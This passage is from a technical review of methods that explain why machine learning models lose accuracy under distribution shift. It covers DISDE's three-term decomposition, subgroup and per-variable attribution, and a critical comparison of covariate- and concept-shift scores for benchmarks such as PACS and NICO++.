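The training and test losses are simple averages over held-out examples. The averages over S are harder to compute because nobody can draw examples from S, so DISDE reweights the training and test examples. With equal sample sizes, the correct weights are the overlap weights, q(x)/(p(x)+q(x)) for a training example and p(x)/(p(x)+q(x)) for a test example. Each weight is the probability that an example with input x came from the other domain, so a domain classifier can estimate it without class labels. In the training data, photographs get a weight of 0.14, paintings 0.50 and sketches 0.86. In the test data, photographs get 0.86 and sketches 0.14.

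Test sets are usually smaller than training sets, and this distorts the classifier's probabilities. Let α be the share of the pooled examples that come from the test domain, and π(x) the probability that an example with input x does. With 9,000 training and 1,000 test examples, α is 0.1 and π is only 0.4 for sketches, although sketches are six times as frequent in the test domain. Using π and 1−π directly as weights would give a shared distribution of (0.13, 0.37, 0.49), which is close to the test inputs, and a conditional term of 0.087 instead of 0.073. The result would then depend on how many examples someone happened to collect. Cai and colleagues correct for this by dividing both weights by the same quantity:

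w_P = π / ((1−α)π + α(1−π)) for training examples

w_Q = (1−π) / ((1−α)π + α(1−π)) for test examples

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the model's average loss on held-out examples from each domain.
2. Pool the inputs, record α, and train a domain classifier that outputs probabilities.
3. Compute w_P for each training example and w_Q for each test example.
4. Take the weighted average of the losses in each sample, dividing by the sum of the weights. This gives E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q].
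5. Subtract neighbouring averages to get the three terms.

Neither the model nor the domain classifier should score examples that it saw in training. If the model did, overfitting would look like a shift. For the domain classifier, Cai and colleagues split the data into parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the other parts.

A poor domain classifier leads DISDE to misallocate the drop. In the extreme case, the classifier has learned nothing and gives every example the same probability. All the weights are then equal, so the weighted averages equal the original losses, and DISDE assigns the whole rise of 0.19 to the conditional term. This classifier would still pass one of the checks that Cai and colleagues recommend, that the average predicted probability should match the share of test examples. It would fail a balance check, because photographs would still make up 60% of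 one sample and 10% of the other, whereas with correct weights they make up 27% of both.

An overconfident classifier gives almost all examples a weight near zero, so the averages depend on a few examples and become very noisy. In theory, the classifier should be somewhat more flexible than the one that predicts best, but Cai and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to choose how flexible it should be.

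### How the split depends on the reference distribution

A simpler decomposition leaves out S and has only two steps, one for the inputs and one for the labels. The analyst must choose which to change first, and the order changes the result. Changing the inputs first raises the loss from 0.15 to 0.25, and changing the labels afterwards adds 0.09. Changing the labels first raises the loss to only 0.19, so the conditional part is 0.04 and the inputs account for the remaining 0.15.

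The two results differ because they average the same gap over different inputs. The gap between R_Q and R_P is zero for photographs and 0.10 for paintings and sketches. Paintings and sketches make up 40% of the training inputs but 90% of the test inputs, so the average gap is 0.04 over the training inputs and 0.09 over the test inputs.

Averaging over all orders avoids having to choose one, and gives the Shapley value from game theory. *Why Did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach, treating attribution as a cooperative game in which the shifts are the players. With two factors, the conditional part is the average of 0.04 and 0.09, which is 0.065. This equals the average gap over an even mixture of training and test inputs, so the Shapley value also implies a particular reference distribution.

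| Inputs over which the gap is averaged | Due to inputs | Due to conditional shift | Conditional share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs (labels change first) | 0.150 | 0.040 | 21% |
| Even mixture (Shapley value) | 0.125 | 0.065 | 34% |
| Shared distribution (DISDE) | 0.117 | 0.073 | 39% |
| Test inputs (inputs change first) | 0.100 | 0.090 | 47% |

All four rows are correct, but they measure different quantities. The last row gives how much the test loss would fall if the test inputs kept the training domain's labelling rule. Developers often want this number, but estimating it requires training data wherever the test inputs lie. The DISDE row measures how much the change in labelling matters where both domains have data, so an analyst can estimate it under much weaker conditions. A claim that conditional shift "caused 39% of the drop" therefore needs to include the reference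 distribution.

Some methods consider the possible causes in a fixed order. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model Validation* (2026) examines why models become worse at separating borrowers who default from those who repay. It first tests whether a change in the composition of the borrowers explains the deterioration, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes whatever remains to degradation of the model itself. The remainder therefore depends on the order of the tests and includes any errors made in the earlier steps.

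### Tests on census data

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts whose causes they knew. The task was to predict from 2018 US census data whether a person was employed, and both the model and the domain classifier were random forests. In one experiment, they left education out of the inputs, trained a model on West Virginia and tested it on Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. In the other two, the training sample had too many people aged 25 or under, as a sample collected near a college campus might, and the test data came from the general population. The table gives the terms in percentage points of accuracy lost. Their standard errors range from 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the term and the estimation method.

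| Training data | Familiar-input term | Conditional term | New-input term | Repair | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61% → 70% |
| Only people up to 25 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Add data from all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the training data | 69% → 80% |

In every case, DISDE attributed most of the drop to the kind of shift that Cai and colleagues had created. In the sample of people aged 25 and under, the domain classifier also relied most on age, and an analyst can use this to decide whom to survey.

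The advice about repairs has weaker support. In the third experiment, the new-input term is the largest, so the rules above suggest collecting new data. Yet reweighting worked very well, because the training data included some older people, though too few. Cai and colleagues point out that the familiar-input term is larger here than in the second experiment, but it is still well under half of the new-input term. Knowing that the training data covered all ages was more informative than knowing the sizes of the terms.

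Part of the nine-point gain in Maryland from adding education may come from a better model and not from removing the conditional shift, because education helps to predict employment in any state. Cai and colleagues also evaluated the repaired models on the same test data they had used for the diagnosis. They expect this to matter little in most reasonable uses, which is plausible for a single repair but less so for a long series.

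The open-source package WhyShift implements DISDE, and *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses the method to find out why a pretrained model for tabular data loses accuracy in new domains.

### The choice of inputs decides which shift appears

The West Virginia experiment produced a conditional shift only because the inputs left out education. Suppose that in both states, 80% of people with a degree and 60% of people without one have jobs, and that 20% of West Virginians and 40% of Marylanders have a degree. If X includes education, P(Y|X) is the same in both states and the shift is a pure covariate shift. If X leaves it out, the same people and jobs produce a conditional shift, because the probability of employment for people who otherwise look the same is 64% in West Virginia and 68% in Maryland.

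A large conditional term therefore means that the chosen inputs do not account for the change. The cause may be a missing variable, as in this experiment, or a real change in behaviour or in how people recorded the labels. DISDE can't distinguish these, so the analyst needs to know something about the subject. Adding variables indiscriminately can reduce the overlap between the domains, and Cai and colleagues warn in particular against including a column that names the dataset.

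DISDE can also use any other summary Z of an example in place of X. Z can be a subset of the inputs, metadata such as the date, or the features a network has learned, as in Cai and colleagues' experiment on satellite images. If Z is the label, the outer terms measure the effect of changed label frequencies, and the middle term measures how much the loss changed within each class.

In the epidemic example, the classifier that predicts illness whenever a person has the symptom misses 20% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both domains. So when Z is the label, the middle term is zero, and DISDE correctly attributes the whole rise in error, from 11% to 15%, to the higher frequency of illness.

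### Why a small conditional term doesn't rule out a conditional shift

The same epidemic gives very different results for two classifiers when Z is the symptom. The terms are in percentage points of added error, and the second row adds up to 3.9 instead of 4 because of rounding.

| Classifier | Error, training → epidemic | Familiar-input term | Conditional term | New-input term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
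| Calls everyone healthy | 10% → 50% | 4.5 | 22.9 | 12.6 |
| Calls people with the symptom ill | 11% → 15% | 5.1 | 0.1 | −1.3 |

P(Y|X) changed by the same large amount in both rows, but for the second classifier the change has two opposite effects that cancel almost exactly. Its error rate falls from 53% to 11% among people with the symptom, because far more of them are ill, and rises from 2% to 18% among people without it. Over the shared distribution, these changes contribute −11.4 and +11.5 points to its error rate.

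The conditional term describes the effect of a shift on one model's average loss, so its value may differ for another model tested on the same data. A term near zero means that the new labels barely changed the model's average loss. It isn't evidence that P(Y|X) stayed the same, because increases in loss on some inputs can cancel decreases on others. When there are only a few kinds of input, computing R_Q − R_P separately for each one reveals these cancellations.

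The input terms have a related weakness, since they don't distinguish inputs the model handles badly from inputs whose labels nobody could predict well. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a variant based on regret, which is the model's loss minus the loss of a reference model trained on the domain in question. Their example is an employment model trained on people of all ages. They compare its accuracy on people up to 25 with its accuracy on people aged 18 and over, so the shared distribution covers roughly ages 18 to 25. Accuracy falls in the first step, when children leave the data, because children rarely have jobs and are easy to predict. Regret increases in this step and again in the last, when older people enter. In that last step the model becomes more accurate but falls further behind what a model fitted to the older people could achieve.

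DISDE also compares only two domains at a time and applies only to losses that are averages over examples. This excludes the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and accuracy on the worst subgroup. DISDE needs labelled test data to estimate two of its three terms. Without test labels, an analyst can still train the domain classifier and estimate the familiar-input term, which uses only training labels.

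### Dividing the drop by variable

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) also ranks individual variables, so that a hospital can see which of its patients' characteristics matter when covariate shift causes most of a drop. The method first divides the inputs into baseline variables, such as age and sex, and the remaining covariates, such as diagnoses. It then changes the distribution of the baseline variables, next that of the covariates given the baseline variables, and finally that of the labels given both. Because the labels change last, the conditional part is an average over the test inputs, as in the last row of the table on reference distributions.

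To rank the variables within the covariate part or the label part, Feng and colleagues imagine a shift that involves only a subset s of them. For the covariate part, the variables in s take their test distribution while the others keep their training distribution given s. For the label part, the new label probability may depend only on the old probability, the baseline variables and s. It has to depend on the old probability because otherwise the imagined shift would discard the predictive value of the other variables, and labels would appear to shift even when nothing had changed.

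The score of a subset measures how well the imagined shift reproduces the real changes in loss across different kinds of people:

v(s) = 1 − E[(Δ_s − Δ)²] / E[Δ²]

Here Δ is the real change in loss for one kind of person, and Δ_s is the change under the imagined shift. Suppose accuracy falls by 10 points in one group and 20 in another of equal size, and a shift in income alone would lower it by 10 and 15 points. The score for income is then 1 − 25/500 = 0.95. A variable's importance is its Shapley value, the average amount by which adding it to a subset raises the score. Sixteen variables have 65,536 subsets, so the method samples subsets and widens its confidence intervals to account for the sampling.

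Scoring the pattern of changes as well as their average helps when variables influence each other. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues shifted only one variable, which affected another. Their method ranked the shifted variable higher, while three other methods ranked the affected one higher.

They also applied the method to two real shifts. A model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days was 70% accurate on general patients but 53% accurate on patients with heart failure. The drop was mainly due to covariate shift. Comparing the average of each variable between the two groups helped little, because nearly all the averages differed significantly. The decomposition identified two diagnoses: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because over 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients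 reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals were too wide to show which diagnosis mattered more.

In the other case, the accuracy of a model that predicts who has public health insurance fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. The main cause was a change in the relation between inputs and labels, and income was clearly the most important variable. Feng and colleagues suggest that differences in the cost of living may explain this change. Different income limits for public insurance would have the same effect, and the decomposition can't distinguish these explanations.

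Both levels of the method assume that the training data cover the test inputs. Feng and colleagues mention a possible extension that would restrict the analysis to the common support, as DISDE does.

### Dividing the drop by subgroup

Averages can also hide the people whom a shift harms most. A model's accuracy might be only 2 points lower at one hospital than at another, 83% instead of 85%, but 20 points lower for a small group of patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a framework called SHIFT to find such groups. The user chooses a minimum group size and the smallest drop in accuracy that would matter in practice. SHIFT then tests whether covariate shift has lowered accuracy by more than that amount in any group of at least that size, and does the same for conditional shift.

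Searching through many groups will always turn up some that look bad by chance. SHIFT therefore uses one part of the data to find a candidate group and the rest to test it. To find the group, it predicts the loss in each domain and selects people for whom the predicted gap is large. In simulations with 8,000 examples per domain, SHIFT detected a conditional shift confined to one subgroup in 56% of repetitions, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard tests of whether distributions differ. For a covariate shift, the rates were 94% for SHIFT and 0% and 46% for the same two tests.

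If SHIFT finds an affected group, its second stage tests whether a shift in only a few variables could explain the drop. The null hypothesis is that a given set of variables adequately explains the drop, and SHIFT flags the set if the data fail to reject this hypothesis. A flagged set is therefore only a candidate explanation, and with little data SHIFT will flag many poor ones.

Singh and colleagues also studied insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana, using a different model, whose accuracy fell by 13.7 points. With SHIFT, they found a group, about half of the Louisiana sample, for which accuracy fell by 19.4 points because of conditional shift, and they flagged demographic variables as an explanation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding about income, because Feng and colleagues treated sex, age and race as baseline variables, which every hypothetical shift could use, and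 so left them out of their ranking.

The diagnosis led to a targeted repair, which updated the model only for the affected people and only with respect to demographics. Singh and colleagues compared it with retraining the model for everyone, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person with public insurance above a random person without it. The AUC was 69.2% for the original model, 73.0% after full retraining and 74.8% after the targeted repair. The confidence intervals for full retraining and the targeted repair overlap considerably, so the targeted repair's overall advantage is uncertain. Full retraining also made predictions worse for some people. In the subgroup it harmed most, its AUC was 41.8%, compared with 66.4% for the targeted repair, though both estimates are very imprecise.

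In their other case study, the diagnosis led to a cause outside the model. A readmission model lost 6.1 points of accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. One subgroup, 42% of the new hospital's patients, lost 15.4 points because of covariate shift. The number of emergency department visits was SHIFT's top candidate for both covariate and conditional shift. Singh and colleagues therefore suspected that the variable meant different things at the two hospitals, and found that each had extracted it from its records differently. After they corrected the extraction, SHIFT no longer found a subgroup with a significant drop from covariate shift.

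## Scoring whole benchmarks by shift in inputs and shift in labelling

DISDE describes how a shift affects one model. Benchmark designers also want to describe the dataset before anyone trains a model on it, to know what a good score would mean. Two research groups have placed image datasets on two axes: how much the inputs differ between domains, and how much the relationship between inputs and labels differs. Their results conflict for PACS, a common domain generalization benchmark (a dataset with several labelled domains, some used for training and others held out for testing). PACS has 9,991 images of seven kinds of objects and creatures, in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.

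### Diversity shift and correlation shift

In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) asked why specialised training methods so rarely beat plain training, which minimises the average error on the pooled training data. They suspected that the usual benchmarks contain two different kinds of shift and that most methods help with only one.

They assume that one fixed rule assigns the labels in every domain, and that it uses only some features of the input. An aeroplane is an aeroplane whatever its colour and whether or not it is flying. Let z stand for the features that the rule ignores, with density p(z) in the training domain and q(z) in the test domain. Ye and colleagues divide the values of z into a set S, which have positive density in only one domain, and a set T, which have positive density in both. They then define two scores:

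D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Diversity shift is the share of each domain's probability that lies on features absent from the other, averaged over the two domains. Correlation shift measures how differently the two domains relate shared features to labels. It weights each feature by the square root of the product of its probabilities in the two domains, so features that are rare in either domain get little weight. Both scores lie between 0 and 1.

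If z is the style of an image and the sketches in PACS are the test domain, the training and test data share no styles, so D_div is 1 and D_cor is 0. Ye and colleagues built another dataset from NICO, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles. In their training data, 96% of the images taken in forests or on grass show animals, and 96% of those taken on snow or beaches show vehicles. In their test data, 90% of the images follow the reverse pattern. The four settings are equally common in the training and test data, so if z is the setting, D_div is 0. The probability of an animal changes by 0.86 in every setting, so D_cor is 0.86.

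This is a spurious correlation rather than a full conditional shift. A photograph of a car on snow shows a car in both domains, so P(Y|X) is unchanged, but P(Y|z), the label distribution given the setting alone, has changed. If the labelling rule is fixed, both scores therefore measure covariate shifts of the whole image, and correlation shift becomes a conditional shift only for a model that relies on the background. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which still uses this taxonomy, calls diversity shift a generalisation of covariate shift and treats correlation shift as a change in a hidden variable that drives both the features and the labels.

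### Estimating the two scores

Analysts rarely have a list of the features that the labelling rule ignores, so Ye and colleagues learn features that differ between the domains:

1. Train a network to predict which domain an example came from, sampling both domains and all classes equally often. The network compresses each image into eight numbers and combines them with the image's label to make its prediction.
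2. Rescale the eight features and estimate their density in each domain, and in each class within each domain, by placing a small bell curve on every example and adding the curves up.
3. Draw 10,000 points from the density of the pooled data.
4. Count a point towards diversity shift if either domain's density there is below 10⁻¹², and towards correlation shift if both densities exceed 5 × 10⁻⁴. Average the terms of each integral over the points, dividing by the pooled density. Bayes' rule turns the class densities into p(y|z) and q(y|z).

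The domain classifier needs the label to detect a correlation shift. In the NICO data, snow is equally common in both domains, so snow alone does not help identify the domain, but a vehicle on snow probably comes from the training data. Sampling the classes equally removes any label shift, which the definitions assume is absent.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras at different sites) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
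| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet (six styles of image) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Office-Home (four styles of image) | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| CelebA (hair colour, correlated with gender) | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a new test set for ImageNet) | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Colored MNIST (digits, correlated with colour) | 0.00 | 0.55 |

Most datasets show mainly one kind of shift, either diversity or correlation. Ye and colleagues checked the estimator on versions of Colored MNIST, setting the strength of the link between colour and class to 0.1 in training and to 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1 in testing. If that strength is the probability that a digit has its class's colour, the definition gives correlation shifts of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00, which are in the right order but slightly low for every nonzero shift. When they coloured the test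 digits blue instead, diversity shift rose to 0.93.

The estimates are less convincing for photographs. For NICO, the known settings give a correlation shift of 0.86, but the estimator found only 0.24. The estimate of 0.49 for ImageNet-V2 may instead be too high, because that test set has ten images per class and the class densities would differ somewhat by chance even if nothing had changed. The diversity estimates can also exceed their theoretical maximum of 1. Camelyon17-WILDS, the hospital dataset, scored 1.07 with a standard error of 0.80, and one run on PACS with a different network gave 2.68.

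### Which training methods help with which shift

Ye and colleagues compared plain training with fifteen specialised methods on four datasets dominated by diversity shift (PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17-WILDS) and three dominated by correlation shift (Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO). On each dataset, a method scored +1 if its accuracy was above the standard error bar of plain training, −1 if it was below, and 0 otherwise. No method beat plain training on both groups. The table lists every method that beat plain training on one group.

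| Method | What it does | Diversity group | Correlation group |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | Hides the most predictive features during training | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | Makes features look alike across training domains | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | Discourages reliance on image style | +1 | −2 |
| Plain training | Minimises average error | 0 | 0 |
| VREx | Penalises unequal error across training domains | −1 | +1 |
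| GroupDRO | Minimises error on the worst group | −1 | +1 |

The same pattern appeared in a small follow-up on ImageNet-V2, where the estimated shift is mostly correlation shift. Plain training reached 32.4% accuracy, compared with 31.0% for SagNet and 28.3% for RSC.

The comparison is better evidence that no method is generally superior than that each method suits one kind of shift. Some of the differences behind the scores are tiny. Plain training happened to have an error bar of 0.0 on PACS, so a method with 81.6% accuracy added a point to its score by beating plain training's 81.5%. The large gains were on Colored MNIST, where the method IRM doubled the accuracy of plain training, from 29.9% to 60.2%. On CelebA, IRM was 1.8 percentage points less accurate than plain training, and no method was more than 0.3 percentage points better. Ye and colleagues also chose the final models differently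 for the two groups. They used labelled data from the test domain for Colored MNIST and CelebA, but not for any dataset in the diversity group. They acknowledge that the size of either shift does not show how hard a dataset is.

### Covariate and concept scores in NICO++

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, object that Ye and colleagues assume a fixed labelling rule, so their scores cannot detect a change in it. They also doubt that anyone can reliably separate the features that matter for the label from those that don't. They compute their own scores from the whole image, and developed them to evaluate a new benchmark, also called NICO++, which has 232,400 photographs of 80 categories. All categories share ten domains, such as grass, water, autumn and dim light, and each has ten more of its own.

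Let L_P(h₁,h₂) be the share of training-domain inputs on which two classifiers h₁ and h₂ give different labels, and L_Q(h₁,h₂) the share of test-domain inputs. The covariate score is the largest gap between these that any two classifiers can produce:

M_cov = max |L_P(h₁,h₂) − L_Q(h₁,h₂)|

The score, which doesn't use labels, is 0 if both domains have the same inputs, because any two classifiers then disagree equally often in both. It is 1 if the domains share no inputs, because two classifiers can then agree on every training image and disagree on every test image. If the classifiers can be any functions, the score equals the total variation distance, ½∫|p(x) − q(x)|dx.

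The concept score compares the labelling functions f_P and f_Q of the two domains. L_P(f_P,f_Q) is the share of training inputs that the two functions label differently, and L_Q(f_P,f_Q) is the same share for test inputs. The score consists of the smaller and the larger of these two shares.

To estimate the scores, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly picked two domains of a dataset at random for training and two for testing. For the covariate score, they trained two networks from scratch to disagree as much as possible on one side and as little as possible on the other, then repeated this with the sides swapped and kept the larger gap. For the concept score, they trained one network to recognise the categories on the training side and another on the test side, and applied each network to both sides. The version Zhang and colleagues published at the CVPR conference in 2023 has the same values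 as the 2022 preprint:

| Dataset | Covariate score | Concept score, smaller | Concept score, larger | Larger concept score minus covariate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 | 0.212 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 | 0.310 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 | 0.267 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 | 0.267 |
| MNIST-M | 0.225 | 0.243 | 0.449 | 0.224 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 | −0.146 |

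### The error bounds and the advice drawn from them

Zhang and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on the test error of any classifier, provided that both labelling functions belong to the set of classifiers that the covariate score covers:

test error ≤ training error + covariate score + smaller concept score

test error ≥ larger concept score − covariate score − training error

The upper bound extends the one by Zhao and colleagues to more than two classes. To see why the lower bound holds, suppose the two labelling functions, f_P and f_Q, disagree on 50% of the test inputs. A classifier must disagree with at least one of them on each of those inputs. Its test error is the rate at which it disagrees with f_Q, so its test error and its rate of disagreement with f_P on the test inputs must add up to at least 50%. Its disagreement with f_P on the test inputs can exceed its training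 error by at most the covariate score, because that score limits how much the disagreement between any two classifiers can grow from one domain to the other.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift, which makes generalisation difficult, and a small concept shift, which keeps it possible. If the test domain's labels contradict those of the training domain, a model that fits the training data well must do badly on the test domain, regardless of how it was trained. By their scores, NICO++ has the largest covariate shift and the smallest concept shift. Ye and colleagues instead recommend testing methods under both kinds of shift they define.

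The argument for a small concept shift is sound whenever the labels really contradict each other. The bounds give less support to the other half of the advice. Zhang and colleagues read the last column of the table as a limit on performance, and say that a larger covariate shift "helps to counteract" a mismatch in labelling. But a larger covariate score only weakens the lower bound on test error and raises the upper bound, without reducing the error itself. The value of −0.146 for NICO++ means that the lower bound does not constrain the error on that dataset.

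The upper bound is loose as well. For a classifier with no training error, it allows a test error of up to 76% on PACS and 49% on NICO++. A loose bound can still be informative if it moves with the true error. Chen and Xia found that, on PACS, a bound based on their own measures was far above the test error but followed the same trend during training.

Zhang and colleagues also support their advice by showing that results vary less between random seeds on NICO++ than on PACS. With plain training, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.10 points on NICO++ and 0.82 points on PACS. They attribute the difference to the smaller concept shift in NICO++, but NICO++ is also 23 times as large as PACS.

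### The conflict over PACS

Ye and colleagues found that PACS has a large diversity shift and no correlation shift. Zhang and colleagues gave it a concept score of 0.434 to 0.537, which would mean that the two sides label around half of all images differently. Both can be right only if the labelling changes in a way that Ye and colleagues' score misses. Their score could miss such a change, because they assume that the labelling rule is fixed, but it is hard to see what the change would be, since a sketch of a horse and a photograph of a horse are both labelled "horse".

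The concept score requires applying the training domain's labelling function to test images, but the function has no fixed value for images unlike any in the training data. Zhang and colleagues use a trained network's predictions for these values. If a network trained on photographs and paintings classifies a sketched horse as a dog, the error is counted as a difference between the domains' labelling rules.

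The MNIST-M row of Zhang and colleagues' table supports this explanation. MNIST-M is an older dataset of handwritten digits pasted onto patches of photographs, and they treated each of 200 background photographs as a separate domain. A 7 is labelled 7 on any background, so the labelling rule is the same in every domain and the true concept score is 0. The estimate was 0.243 to 0.449, not far below the scores for PACS.

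In a controlled experiment, the same effect grew with the distance between domains. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, studied scores computed by training a predictor on each of two datasets, swapping the predictors, and measuring the loss in accuracy. In a task with two input variables, Oda kept P(Y|X) identical and moved only the inputs apart. The score should have stayed at zero, but it rose from 0.001 to 0.051 at a separation of 2, and to 0.346 at a separation of 4. It reached 0.80 for images that differed only by a rotation of 90 degrees, even though both predictors used the same fixed image features. Scores were lower, between 0.04 and 0.10, for pairs of real tabular datasets in which Oda had shifted only the inputs. These scores are not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' scores, since Oda subtracts the error that a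 predictor makes on its own domain. Still, the results show that swapping predictors can produce a large score under pure covariate shift, and that the risk is greatest when the domains are as distinct as photographs and sketches.

Errors on unfamiliar images also depend on how a model was trained. CLIP is a pretrained model that classifies images by comparing them with short text descriptions. *SHED* (2026) reports that a common method of tuning those descriptions on the training domains made CLIP less accurate on PACS than it was without tuning. A concept score computed from the tuned model would therefore be higher than one computed from the original, even though the labels are the same.

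### Checking the scores against the errors of trained models

The lower bound can be tested against other researchers' results. For PACS, the training error and test error of any classifier should add up to at least 0.537 − 0.325, or about 21%. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) reports the accuracy of plain training for all six ways to divide the four PACS domains into two for training and two for testing, the same kind of split that Zhang and colleagues used. The last column shows the smallest training error for which the bound would hold.

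| Training domains | Test domains | Test error | Training error the bound requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art, sketches | Cartoons, photographs | 9% | 12% |
| Art, cartoons | Photographs, sketches | 13% | 8% |
| Cartoons, sketches | Art, photographs | 15% | 6% |
| Cartoons, photographs | Art, sketches | 17% | 5% |
| Photographs, sketches | Art, cartoons | 17% | 4% |
| Art, photographs | Cartoons, sketches | 28% | 0% |
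| Average | | 16% | 5% |

Networks usually fit a training set of a few thousand images much better than this, so the bound probably fails in most of the splits. This alone does not decisively refute the bound, because the 21% is an average over random splits, and a single easy split may fall below it. The two estimates behind the 21% also have margins of about 0.05 each, which is enough to cover the shortfall in the average.

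The test errors are more informative when used to recompute the concept score. The six splits form three pairs, such as art and cartoons against photographs and sketches, with one network trained on each side. If the true labels stand in for the tested side's labelling rule, each network's test error is the rate at which the two sides' rules disagree there. Averaged over the three pairs, the smaller error is 0.126 and the larger is 0.204. Zhang and colleagues' values for the same dataset were 0.434 and 0.537. The images and labels are the same, so the difference must come from the networks and how the researchers trained and applied them. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues' networks learned less. Zhang and colleagues trained the networks for the covariate score from scratch, and if they did the same for the concept score, a few thousand images would have been too few for a large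 network.

The recomputed range is close to the 0.152 to 0.192 that Zhang and colleagues found for NICO++, so NICO++ may not have the unusually low concept shift claimed for it. Their own experiments on NICO++ also suggest this. A plainly trained network misclassified 23% of the images from two new domains, even after training on four others. That error is higher than the average for PACS, although NICO++ is also harder because it has 80 categories instead of seven.

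With a larger concept score of 0.204, the lower bound for PACS becomes negative and no longer conflicts with any result. Even the recomputed score overstates the change in labelling, because it counts every mistake the networks make. The network trained on art and cartoons classified 99.3% of the photographs correctly. A single rule can therefore account for nearly all the labels in both the photographs and the training images, so there can be little conditional shift between these domains.

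### Errors in the other estimates

The covariate score for PACS is almost certainly too low. A total variation distance of 0.325 would mean that the best possible domain classifier is right only 66% of the time when both domains are equally common, but a person could tell photographs from sketches more accurately than that. *What's in a Latent?* (2025) measured how well the features of pretrained networks separate the domains of several datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. PACS scored between 0.54 and 0.85, depending on the network, even though the networks were not trained to recognise domains.

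Ye and colleagues' diversity estimate of 0.81 conflicts with the covariate score too. Total variation should be at least 0.81, because it equals diversity shift only if the domains have identical densities wherever they overlap, and is larger otherwise. *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (2023), which uses diversity shift to check whether generated images bring the PACS domains closer together, calls the two measures equivalent, though they are equal only under that condition. Ye and colleagues held out one domain at a time and Zhang and colleagues held out two, but in both designs every test image has a style absent from the training data.

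The low score probably results from the search for the two classifiers. Apart from sampling error, no pair of networks can give a gap larger than the true maximum, so a search that stops early underestimates the score. This may have happened with DomainNet, where the larger and smaller concept scores differ by 0.365 but the covariate score is 0.302. By definition, the difference cannot exceed the covariate score, because the two labelling functions are themselves a pair of classifiers, though the discrepancy is within the margins of error. A covariate score that is too low makes the lower bound on test error too high. For PACS, any covariate score above 0.537 would remove the bound, even with the original concept score.

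The correlation shift of 0.00 is also weak evidence. Ye and colleagues' two scores cannot add up to more than 1, because √(pq) is never larger than the average of p and q. PACS has a diversity shift of 0.81, so its correlation shift could be at most 0.19, however much the labels had changed. When Ye and colleagues increased the diversity shift in Colored MNIST while holding the link between colour and class fixed in each domain, the estimated correlation shift fell. Oda proves a similar limit for another measure of conditional shift and recommends drawing no conclusion from a small value when the inputs are easy to tell apart.

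The density threshold may lower the score further. If the eight features were independent and normally distributed, their density would exceed 5 × 10⁻⁴ only in a small region around the mean containing about one example in 7,600. Learned features are usually correlated and more concentrated, and the results on Colored MNIST show that the threshold doesn't always hide a shift. But points where the lower of the two densities falls between the two thresholds count towards neither score, and the estimator missed most of the known correlation shift in NICO.

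So the evidence favours Ye and colleagues' description of PACS as a dataset of new inputs, mainly because a single network can label several of the domains well and the class names mean the same thing in every style. Ye and colleagues' correlation score adds little support.

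## Measuring conditional shift with domain classifiers and optimal transport

Two methods from 2026 measure conditional shift without swapping predictors between domains, but they differ in how they treat inputs that can occur in only one domain. Oda's conditional Jensen–Shannon discrepancy (CJSD) compares labels only at inputs that can occur in both domains and counts all others as zero. Chen and Xia's DataShifts algorithm pairs training inputs with the nearest available test inputs and compares labels across the pairs, however far apart the inputs are.

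### Guessing the domain with and without the label

Suppose someone pools equal numbers of training and test examples, draws one at random, and asks which domain it came from. Let Z be the answer. Before anyone sees the example, the uncertainty about Z is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Seeing the input X reduces this uncertainty if the two domains have different inputs. Seeing the label Y as well reduces it further only if the label contains information about the domain that the input did not. Mutual information, written I, is the average reduction, and it obeys a chain rule:

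I(Z;X,Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X)

The first term on the right measures the change in inputs, and the second is the CJSD. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) had already interpreted these terms as covariate shift and concept shift. Oda adds a simple way to estimate them and an analysis of the errors.

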